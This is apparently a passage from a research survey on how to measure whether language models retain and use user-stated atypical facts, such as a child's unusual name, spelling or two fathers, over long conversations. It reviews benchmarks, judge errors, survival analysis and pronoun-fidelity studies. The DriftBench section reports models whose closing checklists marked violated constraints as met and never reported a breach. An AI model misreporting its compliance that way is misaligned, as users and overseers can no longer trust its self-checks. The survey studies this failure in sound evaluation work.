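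A bad recall probe probably explains most of the use-only forks. Nine of the ten came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These two models restated the constraint in 1 of 20 forks in the audit, but did so after 53 of their 59 failures in the main test. In one case, Claude included the bracketed word count that the rule required but refused to state the rule. The published recall probe asks the model to list all its active instructions, which resembles an attempt to extract a confidential system prompt. A direct question about a fact the user stated, such as "What's my son's name?", is less likely to be refused.

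The audit is too small to overturn the main result, but it suggests that 88.6% is a high estimate. The model correctly recalled the constraint for only 3 of the 13 outputs that actually broke it.

### Structured State Anchoring

If a model can state a constraint but does not apply it, software can repeat the constraint just before each response. Zhu and Yuan's method, Structured State Anchoring, adds a list of the active constraints to the prompt at every turn. It also rewrites each constraint as a condition that a program can check. If the finished response fails, the software asks for another, up to twice. A condition for Micheal's name could be that "Michael" does not appear, but it would be much harder to write a condition for the fact that he has two fathers.

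At turn 12, anchoring raised retention from 54.0% to 78.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 88.0% to 96.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A plain reminder produced about half that gain for both models. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-Plus were already at 96.0% and had little room to improve. Adding the list to the prompt accounted for 62% of the recovered compliance and used about 13% more tokens. The checks and retries could add substantial overhead, and they contributed to a rough doubling of Gemini's response time.

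The method can do harm when the list is out of date. An assistant might keep rice off Micheal's menu after the allergist had cleared him to eat it. The researchers tested 35 cases in which the user had revoked or changed a constraint. Given only the conversation, the models followed the old version once. They followed it 26 times when the software kept supplying the old list, and never when it supplied a corrected one.

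### DriftBench

Kruthof's DriftBench, a benchmark of research proposals, also uses forked probes. Each of its 38 briefs sets an objective, five to eight hard constraints, such as a budget or a minimum sample, and a few banned moves. The latest version analyses 2,116 runs, after Kruthof removed 30 leftover pilot runs. In some runs the model writes a single proposal. In the six-turn runs, the user either writes only "Continue" (the neutral condition) or presses for changes (the pressure condition). A checkpointed condition keeps the pressure but adds two turns in which the model goes back over the brief.

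After each of the first five turns, Kruthof uses a forked probe to ask the model to reproduce the objective, constraints and banned moves word for word. A run counts as "knows but violates" if the last probe answer recovers at least 80% of the constraints and banned moves and a model judge gives the final proposal less than the full 4 points for adherence. The label therefore includes runs that scored 3, where the proposal stretched a constraint or handled it ambiguously but did not clearly violate any.

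This probe tests whether the brief is legible, and Kruthof states that it does not test memory. The whole brief is still in a context window that is never more than 6.3% full, so the model only has to copy it. All 1,423 final probes that finished within the output limit passed the 80% mark. Because virtually every run counts as knowing the brief, the knows-but-violates rate is in practice the rate of imperfect adherence. Any recall probe about a fact still in the window has a similar limit. A correct answer about Micheal's parents shows that the model can find the sentence when asked about it, but not that the sentence influenced the note.

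These are the knows-but-violates rates. Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge for the first three columns of figures and GPT-5.4 for the last:

| Model | Neutral | Pressure | Pressure with checkpoints | Pressure (GPT-5.4 as judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 7.9% | 4.1% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.6% | 15.8% | 8.0% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.6% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.0% | 55.4% | 36.0% | 95.9% |
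| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 75.0% | – | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 27.6% | 76.3% | 72.4% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.6% | 93.4% | 92.1% | 96.1% |

Under pressure, the rate ranges from 7.9% to 93.4% with one judge and from 42.1% to 98.7% with the other. GPT-5.4 did best with both judges, but the worst model depended on the judge. Most of the failures Opus found were mild, with 91.1% scoring 3.

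Length alone had little effect on adherence over these six turns. Adherence was imperfect in 33.2% of single proposals, 31.3% of neutral runs and 53.2% of runs under pressure. DriftBench is therefore mainly evidence about pressure, and about models whose first response already falls short. It does not measure a gradual return to defaults.

In one run, for example, the brief on measles outbreaks excluded counties with fewer than 10,000 residents. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote 1,000 in its first proposal and repeated the mistake to the end, marking the constraint as met each time. In forked probes, the model gave 1,000 after turns 2 and 4 but the correct 10,000 after turn 5. An evaluator who probed only once could have classed this run as a failure to recall the brief or a failure to use it, depending on the turn.

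The five commercial models usually reported a constraint as met even when their final proposal had stretched or violated it. In the 282 checks that found such a constraint, the model's closing checklist included it 229 times and marked it as met, sometimes with a hedge, 223 times. No checklist reported a breach. Asking a model whether it has respected a fact is therefore a poor substitute for a use probe.

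Checkpoints helped only some models. They lowered the rate from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B and, with GPT-5.4 as judge, from 98.7% to 86.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rate barely changed for Llama 3.3 70B and the two Gemini models. A checkpoint resembles a recall question left in the scored conversation, so Qwen's improvement suggests how much an unforked probe could distort a test.

Human readers were stricter than the model judge. Kruthof and three other volunteers labelled the constraints in 110 proposals, 109 of which remain in the cleaned data. By their majority labels, 7.7% of single proposals contained an outright violation, compared with 36.6% of those written under pressure and 35.7% of those with checkpoints. The humans found a violation in 30 proposals, but the judge gave only 5 of these a score of 2 or less, which marks a clear violation. The humans also disagreed with each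 other, flagging from 15 to 86 violations in a set of 55 proposals. Only the judge saw the models' closing checklists, and the claims of compliance in them may have raised its scores.

### Errors in the scoring

A strict judge can create a gap between recall and use. Recall answers are short and easy to mark, while scoring the use probe often means judging a whole response. If a stricter judge rejected 10 of the 70 successful notes in the invented table, the recall-only count would rise from 22 to 32 with no change in the model.

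In DriftBench, GPT-5.4 as judge scored adherence 0.535 points lower than Opus did on the same runs. This difference is modest on a scale from 0 to 4, but it reclassified a large share of the runs because 84.5% of the scores under pressure were 3 or 4, on either side of the cut-off. The change in adherence from single proposals to pressure differed between the judges by at most 0.18 points for any model, so comparisons between conditions under one judge are safer than absolute rates.

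In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored student essays. Their scores correlated about equally well with those of human graders, but their average severity differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Moving to a newer version of a judge shifted scores by up to 133 points. Averaging repeated scores made them more consistent but not more accurate, while calibrating a judge on 30 to 100 human-scored essays removed most of the correctable error. Using a panel of similar judges doesn't help much. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the errors of judges within a panel of Qwen3 models had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, so a majority vote mostly repeated the same mistakes.

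A further worry with personal facts is that the judge is a language model with its own defaults, so it may fail to notice "Michael" for the same reason the assistant wrote it. *SEQUOR* (2026) checked its judges on 500 constraint-task pairs, each with one answer written to satisfy the constraint and one written to violate it. An evaluator could do the same with two copies of the teacher's note that differ only in the spelling of the name.

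A plain text search has no such defaults and may be the better tool for names, but it makes other mistakes. As *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out, an exact match for "Federal Bureau of Investigation" misses "the FBI", and rules of this kind also accept some wrong answers. A search for "Michael" would flag a harmless mention of Michael Jackson, and one for "mum" would flag an invitation telling guests' mums when to collect their children.

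Comparing fixed rules with a model judge shows where each goes wrong. In *MemLens* (2026), a memory benchmark that includes images, the judge accepted answers that the rules rejected on 5.4% of items and rejected answers that the rules accepted on 1.0%. Kruthof wrote automatic checks for 104 of the 234 constraints, and they agreed with a model judge 96.3% of the time. But breaches were rare, so two methods that almost always answered "satisfied" would agree nearly as often by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.16. An evaluator should therefore report agreement on the failures separately and read the disputed responses by hand.

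An output token limit can also look like lost recall. Gemini 3.1 Pro initially reproduced only 81.2% of the DriftBench constraints and banned moves, because 166 of its 228 final recall answers hit a 1,024-token limit partway through the list. With a 4,096-token limit, its recall was 100%. The correction raised its knows-but-violates rate under pressure from 18.4% to 25.0% with Opus as judge, and from 53.9% to 80.3% with GPT-5.4.

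Some tasks need no judge because a program can verify the answer exactly. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* tested four open-weight models on 816 problems using a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. It reports that models more often gave an answer that violated a consistent record of the user's conditions than let the record itself become contradictory. This is good evidence that the gap between retaining information and using it does not come only from lenient or severe judges. However, logic problems don't involve assumptions about what families are like.

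## Tracking a fact from turn to turn

Suppose an evaluator runs many conversations like Micheal's, sends a use probe at turn 20, and finds that 74% of the replies respect the fact. That figure doesn't show whether or how the rate changed during the conversations. The rate may have been 98% in the early replies and then fallen gradually, dropped sharply at turn 3 and then stayed level, or been 74% from the first reply onward.

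### Measuring at several depths

To tell these histories apart, the evaluator sends the same forked probe after, for example, turns 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20, and plots persistence as a drift curve. The request has to stay the same because a packing list at turn 5 and a school form at turn 20 give the model different chances to make a mistake. An evaluator who wants several kinds of request can rotate them so that each appears equally often at every depth.

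Scores can start lower in one setting than in another and still fall more slowly. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026) tested how well coding agents follow standing rules as a project goes on, using two programs that let a model edit files, Claude Code and OpenCode. Models generally did worse in OpenCode, but their performance declined less there over successive turns.

### First failures and recoveries

Another approach is to record when each conversation first goes wrong. This is survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until a death or a relapse. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, applied it to nine models that had answered a question correctly and then faced up to eight messages pressing them to change the answer. If *T* is the turn of the first error, the two main quantities are:

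- Hazard: *h*(*t*) = P(*T* = *t* | *T* ≥ *t*), the chance of a first error at turn *t* among conversations that had none before
- Survival: *S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*t*)), the share of conversations with no error up to and including turn *t*

A conversation that ends without an error is "right-censored", meaning its first error, if any, would come after the end of the test. It counts among the conversations at risk until it ends.

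A survival curve falls even when the model is no worse at turn 20 than at turn 1. If the hazard is 5% at every turn, only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of conversations get through 20 turns without an error. The quality of the twentieth reply then depends on how often the model recovers, as these invented cases show:

| Chance that a right reply follows a wrong one | No error in 20 turns | Persistence at turn 20 |
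|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 95% |
| 20% | 36% | 80% |
| 0% | 36% | 36% |

If the assistant has a 95% chance of recovering after an error, the errors are independent slips and there is no drift. If it never recovers, it keeps writing "Michael" after the first time. The survival curves are identical in both cases, so an evaluator should report persistence and the recovery rate alongside the curves.

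In some experiments, a model can't recover after a failure. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, gave eight models a version of the marshmallow test, in which an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or hold out for a larger one. Taking the small reward ended the run. Overall, 17.6% of agents took it, but 6.2% did so at the outset, so the length of the interaction can't explain about a third of the failures. A conversation continues after the assistant misspells a name, so analysing only the first error would discard everything the assistant wrote afterwards.

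A falling hazard can also mislead. Imagine that half the facts in a test have a 10% chance of failing at each turn and the other half never fail. The overall hazard drops from 5% at turn 1 to 1.2% at turn 20 because most of the fragile facts have already failed, although no fact has become safer. This kind of selection may explain one result reported by Li and colleagues. An abrupt change from one user message to the next raised the hazard, but a large accumulated change went with a lower hazard. They suggest that the models adapted, but the conversations that survived several changes may also have been less likely to fail from the start.

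Recovery after a correction needs a separate test. If the user writes "It's Micheal" at turn 9, correct spellings after that show how the model handles a fact the user has just repeated. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, recommends keeping such repairs out of the main persistence score. The rest of the conversation can also affect the repair. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) asked models to reconsider an answer within the same conversation, and notes that this mixes the effects of the request and the history. A cleaner control would send the original question and the correction together in a new conversation.

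### Four things that grow together

By turn 20, the user has sent more messages, and more text separates the latest one from the fact. More of that text is about things that suit an ordinary family, and the model may have reread its own "Michael" several times. A normal conversation increases all four at once, so an evaluator has to build conditions that change one at a time:

| Possible cause | What the evaluator changes | What stays the same |
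|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | Splits the same filler into 4 long exchanges or 20 short ones | Total text and its subject |
| Distance from the fact | Puts 1,000 or 20,000 tokens of neutral text after the fact | Number of turns and kind of text |
| Competing content | Fills the turns with mums, dads and other Michaels, or with bus timetables | Number of turns and tokens |
| The model's own mistakes | Edits its earlier replies to contain "Michael", "Micheal" or no name | User's messages and total length |

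The version with no name is needed because a correct reply repeats the fact, so comparing only right and wrong replies would mix the harm of a mistake with the help of a reminder. For the same reason, the evaluator should measure distance from the last mention of the fact as well as from the first. The competing content should also be free of the kind of pressure DriftBench applies.

Several studies have looked at how a model's own mistakes affect its later answers. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) inserted errors into models' histories at chosen rates. Models made more new errors when their histories contained more errors, and text length alone did not explain the increase. Larger models were no less affected, but Qwen3 models with extended reasoning did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

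A model that does well on a problem in an error-free conversation can still do badly on it after earlier mistakes. *Pigeonholing* (2026) correlated models' accuracy on problems with and without earlier mistakes in the conversation. For Gemma 2 9B, the correlation was 0.30 after two mistakes and about zero after ten. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was still 0.73 after two. A mistake can also influence a model that has recognised it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) selected cases in which a model had correctly judged a draft solution to be wrong. On a number puzzle, GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than without a draft, though models in the Nemotron family partly recovered.

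A mistake can also survive outside the conversation. If the assistant has saved the invitation as a file, editing its earlier replies doesn't remove "Michael" from the file. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) varies the record of an action separately from its lasting result, and its title states the main finding. In *EvoCode-Bench*, agents could often carry out a request when they started from a correct version of the project but failed when they started from their own accumulated work.

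Fixed transcripts would make all these conditions easy to control, but a transcript written by one model brings that model's successes and mistakes into the test of another. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models with a simulated user who reacts to each reply, then swapped conversations between models that had passed and failed the same scenario. When the failing model received the passing model's conversation up to the last message, its result changed to a pass 62.5% of the time. When the passing model received the failing model's conversation, 60.4% of passes became failures. Giving a model its own earlier conversation changed none of the results. An evaluator could run live conversations first, to measure how they go overall, and then edit copies of them to isolate the causes.

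### What the 2025 starting point measured

Later work on long conversations usually starts from the 39% drop in scores that Laban and colleagues found when the user spread an instruction over several messages. They split 600 instructions into pieces called shards. In one, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then reveals in later messages how fast he makes snowballs, how many he needs and how quickly they melt. The models also received the original instruction in one message (the full condition) and all the pieces as a list in one message (the concat condition). Scores with the list were 95.1% of those with the original, so the rewording accounts for little of the loss.

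With ten runs of each task, the researchers could separate two kinds of decline. Aptitude is the score at the 90th percentile of the runs, a near-best case. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Spreading the instruction over several turns lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. The distinction also matters for facts. An assistant that always misspells Micheal's name on four of ten kinds of document has the same average as one that misspells it in four of ten runs on every kind, but only the second is unpredictable. A single run of each conversation can't distinguish the two. With randomness set to its minimum for both the model and the simulated user, the gap was still about 30 points, since one different word early on can change everything after it.

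Early assumptions seem to cause part of the trouble. On programming and mathematics tasks, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the final fifth. This is a correlation, but it suggests that evaluators should test facts that arrive after a draft as well as before one. For example, if a parent asks for the invitation first and mentions the two fathers afterwards, a draft signed "Mum and Dad" may already be in the context window.

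Restating the information only partly restored GPT-4o's performance. On four of the tasks, the model scored 93.0 when given the full instruction and 59.1 when given it in pieces. When the user repeated every piece in a final message, it scored 76.6. That message contained everything the model needed, so the remaining gap must come from something else in the conversation, such as the model's own earlier attempts.

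The models also made less use of the middle of the conversation. In a summarising task, documents arrived over eight turns, and 20% of the citations in the final summaries were to documents from turn 8, compared with 8% to documents from turn 2 or turn 3. The imbalance was usually smaller in stronger models.

Even so, these results don't show how well a model retains a stated fact from turn to turn. The loss appeared once the instruction was split in two, and splitting it into as many as eight pieces made little further difference. The user also kept supplying information that changed the whole answer. The researchers found no such loss in translation, where a model can handle each new passage separately. They scored each conversation by its best answer at any turn, which is reasonable for problem solving but would hide the later loss of a fact. They also did not measure the models' defaults.

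Laban's team has since tested newer models. According to The Decoder's news report on that work, *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the report describes a comparison between the pieces and the single list, and the 2025 drop would have been about 36% on that basis.

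### Newer models and changing requests

Two members of the original team returned to the subject with requests that change during the conversation. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, took problems with known answers and wrote earlier turns that lead up to them. The user could reveal a missing detail, revise one, or switch to a related task that keeps some of the same details. These are GPT-5.5's scores, with each type of change occurring twice:

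| Condition | Mathematics | Database queries | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 99.0% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 86.0% |
| Details revealed | 96.0% | 76.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| Details revised | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| Task switched | 87.5% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| All three types | 80.5% | 71.0% | 57.0% | 80.0% |

GPT-5.5 now does only slightly worse in mathematics when details are revealed gradually, but still much worse in web research. Switching tasks lowered performance more than gradual disclosure did in mathematics and database queries. Task switching also most resembles Micheal's conversation, where the user moves from an invitation to a packing list to a note and expects the facts about the boy to carry over. However, the details in these problems were mostly ordinary quantities and conditions, and the study did not measure whether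 they conflicted with a default.

Accuracy in mathematics also fell as the researchers added more changes of any one type. The decline could be drift, but each change also added a turn, more text and more outdated material, so these results don't identify the cause. Restating the current request in full at every turn raised GPT-5.5's score on database queries after task switches from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached with a single message. Difficulty finding the current request therefore explains much of the loss, but probably not all of it.

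Some of the largest drops had a different cause. GPT-5.1 fell from 72% to zero on software repair because it used up its allowance of 100 actions per turn, mostly searching through files. An evaluator who saw only the scores might have concluded that it had lost track of the request completely.

Chen and colleagues give more encouraging evidence about explicit facts. The nine models they tested passed only 43–60% of all 490 scenarios, but passed 87–96% of those that tested whether a model could keep several stated details straight despite distractions. The low overall scores came mainly from scenarios in which the model should have noticed that a plan had grown too large or no longer made sense. The average pass rate on those was about 25%. When the researchers put all the user's information into one message, the models passed many of the scenarios they had consistently failed.

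A smaller study came closer to testing a fact against a default. The coding experiment in *Repair as Representational Work* asked Claude Sonnet 5 and ChatGPT 5.5 for a shopping-cart program before giving them the rule about storing money as whole numbers. That first request works as a no-fact control, and only one of the 20 programs followed the rule before the model had heard it. After an unrelated request, the rule survived in all 15 trials that could show a result. It also survived in all eight trials of an extension where the user asked the model to reorganise the whole program.

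This is good evidence that one intervening request does not usually displace a rule. But 23 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 12%, and the programs were only about 40 to 100 lines long. The model had also already written code that followed the rule, so it had a correct example to copy. It would have no such example if a parent mentioned two fathers and then asked for a packing list.

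### Does the loss level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, challenge the idea that a model keeps moving further from what the user asked. At each turn, they gave a test model and a reference model, GPT-4.1, the same conversation and compared the probabilities that the two assigned to the next tokens. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D*ₜ = Σ *q*ₜ(*y*) log [*q*ₜ(*y*) ÷ *p*ₜ(*y*)]

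Here *q*ₜ(*y*) is the test model's probability for continuation *y* at turn *t*, *p*ₜ(*y*) is the reference model's, and the sum runs over all continuations. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. For three open-weight models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, the divergence fluctuated around a stable level over short conversations (eight turns in one test). Reminding the models of the goal at turns 4 and 7 generally lowered that level.

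To estimate that level, the researchers fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *a* + *bD*ₜ + noise

When *b* is negative, the expected change is zero at −*a*/*b*, which they call the equilibrium. The equilibrium was 20.4 for Llama 3.1 8B without reminders and 17.6 with them. They interpret a negative *b* as a force that pulls the model back, but random variation around a fixed level also makes *b* negative, because a lower value tends to follow an unusually high one. If the values at different turns were independent, *b* would be about −1. The flat curves are therefore better evidence of a stable level than the regression.

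This measure has two weaknesses when the fact is personal. Writing "Michael" instead of "Micheal" changes very little of a long letter, so a difference in style could easily affect the divergence more than the misspelling does. The divergence can also shrink while both models get the name wrong, if GPT-4.1 returns to the same default. A use probe with a known right answer avoids both problems.

A stable level is still useful for interpreting a drift curve. In the invented case with a 20% chance of recovery, persistence falls to 85% by turn 5 and levels off at 80% by turn 20. An evaluator who stopped at turn 5 and extended the decline in a straight line would predict far lower persistence.

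### How much of the loss is due to the unusual fact?

A falling curve for Micheal may partly reflect faults that would affect any child. Typical twins allow the evaluator to subtract these. In this invented example, the evaluator runs each conversation in both versions and sends the same use probes at turns 1 and 20:

| Version | Turn 1 | Turn 20 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical fact | 98% | 74% | 24 points |
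| Typical fact | 99% | 94% | 5 points |
| Gap between versions | 1 point | 20 points | 19 points |

The loss specific to atypicality is (98 − 74) − (99 − 94) = 19 points. The model loses the other 5 points even when the fact is ordinary. Comparing the two versions only at turn 20 would give 20 points, which includes the one-point gap from the start.

Some of the 19 points may come from forgetting, which mainly hurts the atypical version, so the evaluator also needs recall probes at both depths.

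The size of the effect also depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. Errors rose from 2% to 26% in the atypical version, which is 24 percentage points or a thirteenfold increase, and from 1% to 6% in the typical version, which is 5 points or a sixfold increase. Errors rose more for the unusual fact by both measures, but the contrast between the two versions looks smaller with ratios. Reporting all four percentages lets readers make either comparison.

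### How many conversations are enough?

Assuming the four percentages are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 19 points would run from about 9 to 29 with 100 conversations in each version, and from about 14 to 24 with 400. Twins share the same filler and requests, so comparing them pair by pair may give a narrower interval.

A full drift curve needs more data than a comparison of two depths, because each point has its own uncertainty. StateTrack-Bench's curve was nearly flat, but it had only 25 probes per model at each depth. At a true rate of 90%, the interval extends about 12 points in either direction, which is wide enough to hide a moderate decline in any one model.

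Extra probes within a conversation add less information than extra conversations. Once the assistant has written "Michael" at turn 8, it is more likely to do so at turn 9, so the two replies are not independent. If *n* is the total number of replies, *m* the number per conversation and ρ the correlation between replies in the same conversation, the effective sample size is roughly:

*n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

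Probing 50 conversations at 20 depths produces 1,000 replies. If replies from the same conversation have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 carry about as much information as 95 independent ones. Li and colleagues allowed for this in one of their analyses by calculating standard errors at the level of the conversation. A simple alternative is the bootstrap, in which the evaluator repeatedly draws whole conversations at random, recalculates the result each time, and checks how much it varies. For twins, the evaluator should draw both versions together.

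The same problem applies to the facts. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* ran each prompt ten times and cautions that the repeats are not fully independent observations. A hundred runs of Micheal's conversation would measure precisely how a model treats that one name, but would provide little evidence about Siobhán, or about a child who can't eat rice. To support a claim about unusual facts in general, the evaluator needs many different facts, and should sample both facts and conversations when estimating uncertainty.

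## Unusual names, pronouns and family structures

Most of the tests described so far concern instructions, idioms or rules for programs. Fewer studies examine facts about people, and many of those are about pronouns. Pronouns are convenient to test because English has only a few and the evaluator can find a model's default by asking for a pronoun before the text supplies one.

### Pronoun fidelity

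*Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024) introduces RUFF, a test made of very short stories. The first sentence of each story introduces someone by occupation and gives their pronoun, as in "The accountant had just eaten a big meal so her stomach was full." The last sentence is about the same person and has a gap where the pronoun belongs. Up to five "distractor" sentences, about another person who uses a different pronoun, can come in between. The stories cover 60 occupations and four sets of pronouns: he, she, singular they, and the newer gender-neutral xe.

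For most of the 37 models, the researchers filled the gap with each of the four pronouns and counted the version the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. In a control without the stated fact, where the models saw only the last sentence, they tended to prefer "he".

With the introduction but no distractors, the best model chose the right pronoun 95% of the time. Accuracy was highest for "he", lower for "she", and lower again for "they" and "xe". But among the larger models of the kind that chatbots use, "xe" was easier than "they", and a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters got "xe" right 96% of the time. So a pronoun that is very rare in the training data can still be easy to copy. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the models' trouble with "they" may reflect the difficulty people have with it when it refers to one specific person.

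A single distractor lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. With five distractors, the largest Llama 2 model was right 37% of the time. Two people who did a sample of the task each scored 99.8%.

These models are now several generations old, and the stories are not conversations. RUFF also has no condition with neutral filler, so each distractor adds both distance and a competing pronoun. Because the right answer is always the first pronoun in the text, a model could get a perfect score without tracking which person each pronoun refers to.

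### Copying the latest pronoun is a different error

A model that gives the wrong pronoun after a distractor may have returned to its default, or it may have repeated the pronoun it read most recently. A test can separate these errors only if they produce different answers. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) studies how processes inside models compete to supply the pronoun, and it includes items that separate the two errors. In one, a technician uses "they" and the next sentence calls a customer "she". Answering "she" for the technician would repeat the latest pronoun, while answering "he" would return to the stereotype for technicians. If the customer had also been "he", that answer would fit both explanations.

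Gautam and colleagues excluded those ambiguous errors from their analysis. Of the remaining errors, between 74% and 93% were copies of the distractor or returns to the answer the model gave without context. Copying was the more common error for most models. In decoder-only models, the type behind most chatbots, copying's share of errors rose with the number of distractors and levelled off just below 85%. Encoder-only models, which read a text in both directions, increasingly returned to their defaults instead. Larger models generally copied more and reverted less.

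The same ambiguity can arise in Micheal's conversation. If the user says at turn 19 that a friend's mum is bringing the cake, and the assistant writes "his mum" in the note about Micheal at turn 20, it may have copied the phrase from the previous message. If the user instead says that the friend's gran is bringing the cake, a copying error would produce "his gran", so "his mum" would be better evidence of reversion.

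The assistant can also copy its own earlier mistakes, so the clearest evidence of reversion comes from conversations where the default has not yet appeared.

### German and newer models

*GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) adapts the test to German, where nouns and articles also show gender. A female vet is "die Tierärztin", so the sentence with the gap already contains a cue for "sie" (she). The paper tests seven models on "er" (he), "sie", and two newer gender-neutral pronouns, "xier" and "en".

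Without an introduction, the models almost always matched "er" and "sie" to the noun but almost never chose a gender-neutral pronoun. When the introduction included a gender-neutral pronoun, they could reproduce it. This is good evidence that a stated fact can override a very strong default when the model uses the fact soon after it is stated.

Distractors caused a large drop in accuracy even with the extra hint from the noun. Between 57% and 95% of the errors repeated the distractor's pronoun, depending on the model and the number of distractors. Across stories with an introduction, average accuracy was 66.5% for "er", 63.2% for "sie", 66.7% for "xier" and 23.5% for "en". The differences among the first three were not statistically significant, though results for "xier" varied widely between models. An unusual pronoun is therefore not always harder to keep than a common one, and a test that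 used only "xier" or only "en" would be misleading.

Training models to reason helps somewhat. *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) compared six models with versions further trained on text generated by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Accuracy on six sets of pronoun tasks rose by 31% in relative terms. Most models still did only slightly better than chance where the study could calculate a chance level, including on RUFF stories with one distractor. Part of the gain came from better instruction-following. Llama 3.3 70B, the only one of the six already trained to follow instructions, got worse on RUFF without distractors.

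None of these studies tested the leading chat models of 2026, which may handle such short stories easily. The results are more useful for designing a test than for estimating how often a current assistant would get a pronoun wrong.

### What a pronoun count misses

A model's choice between four fixed options does not always predict what it will write, which matters because an assistant writes whole letters. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, scored six models on the same items by probability and by the text they generated. The two methods disagreed on 20.2% of items overall and on 24.2% of those with "xe".

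The automatic scoring of generated text looked only at the first pronoun. When two of the researchers read 2,400 of the texts, they found that the wrong pronoun sometimes came later, and that some apparent errors referred to another person. Models also often avoided pronouns by repeating the name or occupation. In other cases, the error was not in a pronoun at all. After reading that Elizabeth's pronouns were he/him/his, some models insisted that Elizabeth was a girl. (The paper cautions that whether such a word misgenders a real person depends on the context.)

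The researchers recommend testing chat systems in dialogue. For Micheal, the evaluator should read the whole note and separately count wording that avoids the stated fact, because a phrase like "his parents" is correct but doesn't show that the model used the fact about two fathers.

### Misgendering in rewritten texts

*ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) tests rewriting, which is closer to what people ask assistants to do. 100 native English speakers wrote 640 short texts about people with various names, titles, occupations and family roles. In April 2025, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote each text as journalism and as humour.

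When the original text used "he" or "she", the models misgendered the person less than 5% of the time. Those texts included 20 about people in stereotypically male occupations who used "she" and 20 about people in stereotypically female occupations who used "he". This suggests that models usually keep a clearly stated pronoun in a single rewrite, even when it goes against the stereotype.

When the original used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added "he" or "she", usually following the stereotype. One message referred to a Mrs. Thompson as "they" throughout. GPT-4o's version used "she" in the narration but kept "they" in a quotation from the original, so the model could evidently copy the pronoun without using it in its own sentences. However, the original's "Mrs." was a conflicting cue, so the model was not relying only on a default.

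Some errors involved couples. In a text where Eli Thompson cooks dinner for "the husband", GPT-4o changed the phrase to "her husband", apparently assuming that anyone with a husband is a woman. When another writer complained that Emma had broken up with them, Gemini called Emma "his partner". A third writer was about to marry Kelsey and call her "my wife", and Gemini wrote that Kelsey was making "an honest man" of the writer. These cases and other problems, such as treating a singular "they" as plural, made up 2.2% of the data.

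The texts did not state the gender of Eli or of either writer, so the errors about couples show the models' defaults and are not reversions. ProText leaves out some of the most atypical combinations, such as a "mom" who uses "he", because its writers found them confusing, so it can't test whether models preserve the facts that conflict most with their defaults.

### Default couples, before and after being told

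An experiment by Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, measured both the default and what happened when the text contradicted it. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote short love stories about a nurse. In some conditions, the story had to begin with "At the altar, the nurse and", either alone or followed by "her partner", "his partner" or "their partner". Each condition produced 201 stories, and three other models judged the nurse's gender and the type of couple. These are their average verdicts:

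| Required opening | Nurse a man | Nurse a woman | Different-sex couple | Same-sex couple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 72.6% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| "At the altar, the nurse and" | 2.3% | 91.7% | 94.9% | 3.3% |
| … "her partner" | 0.7% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 0.7% |
| … "his partner" | 86.7% | 11.6% | 68.3% | 19.9% |
| … "their partner" | 3.5% | 79.1% | 89.9% | 0.7% |

The first two rows show the default, a woman marrying a man. With "his partner", most of the nurses were men, but the judges still read the nurse as a woman 11.6% of the time. In one such story, Sarah has the nurse's early shifts and uniforms, and the "his" in the opening refers to Marcus, the man she is marrying, so the story fits the opening and still keeps the default.

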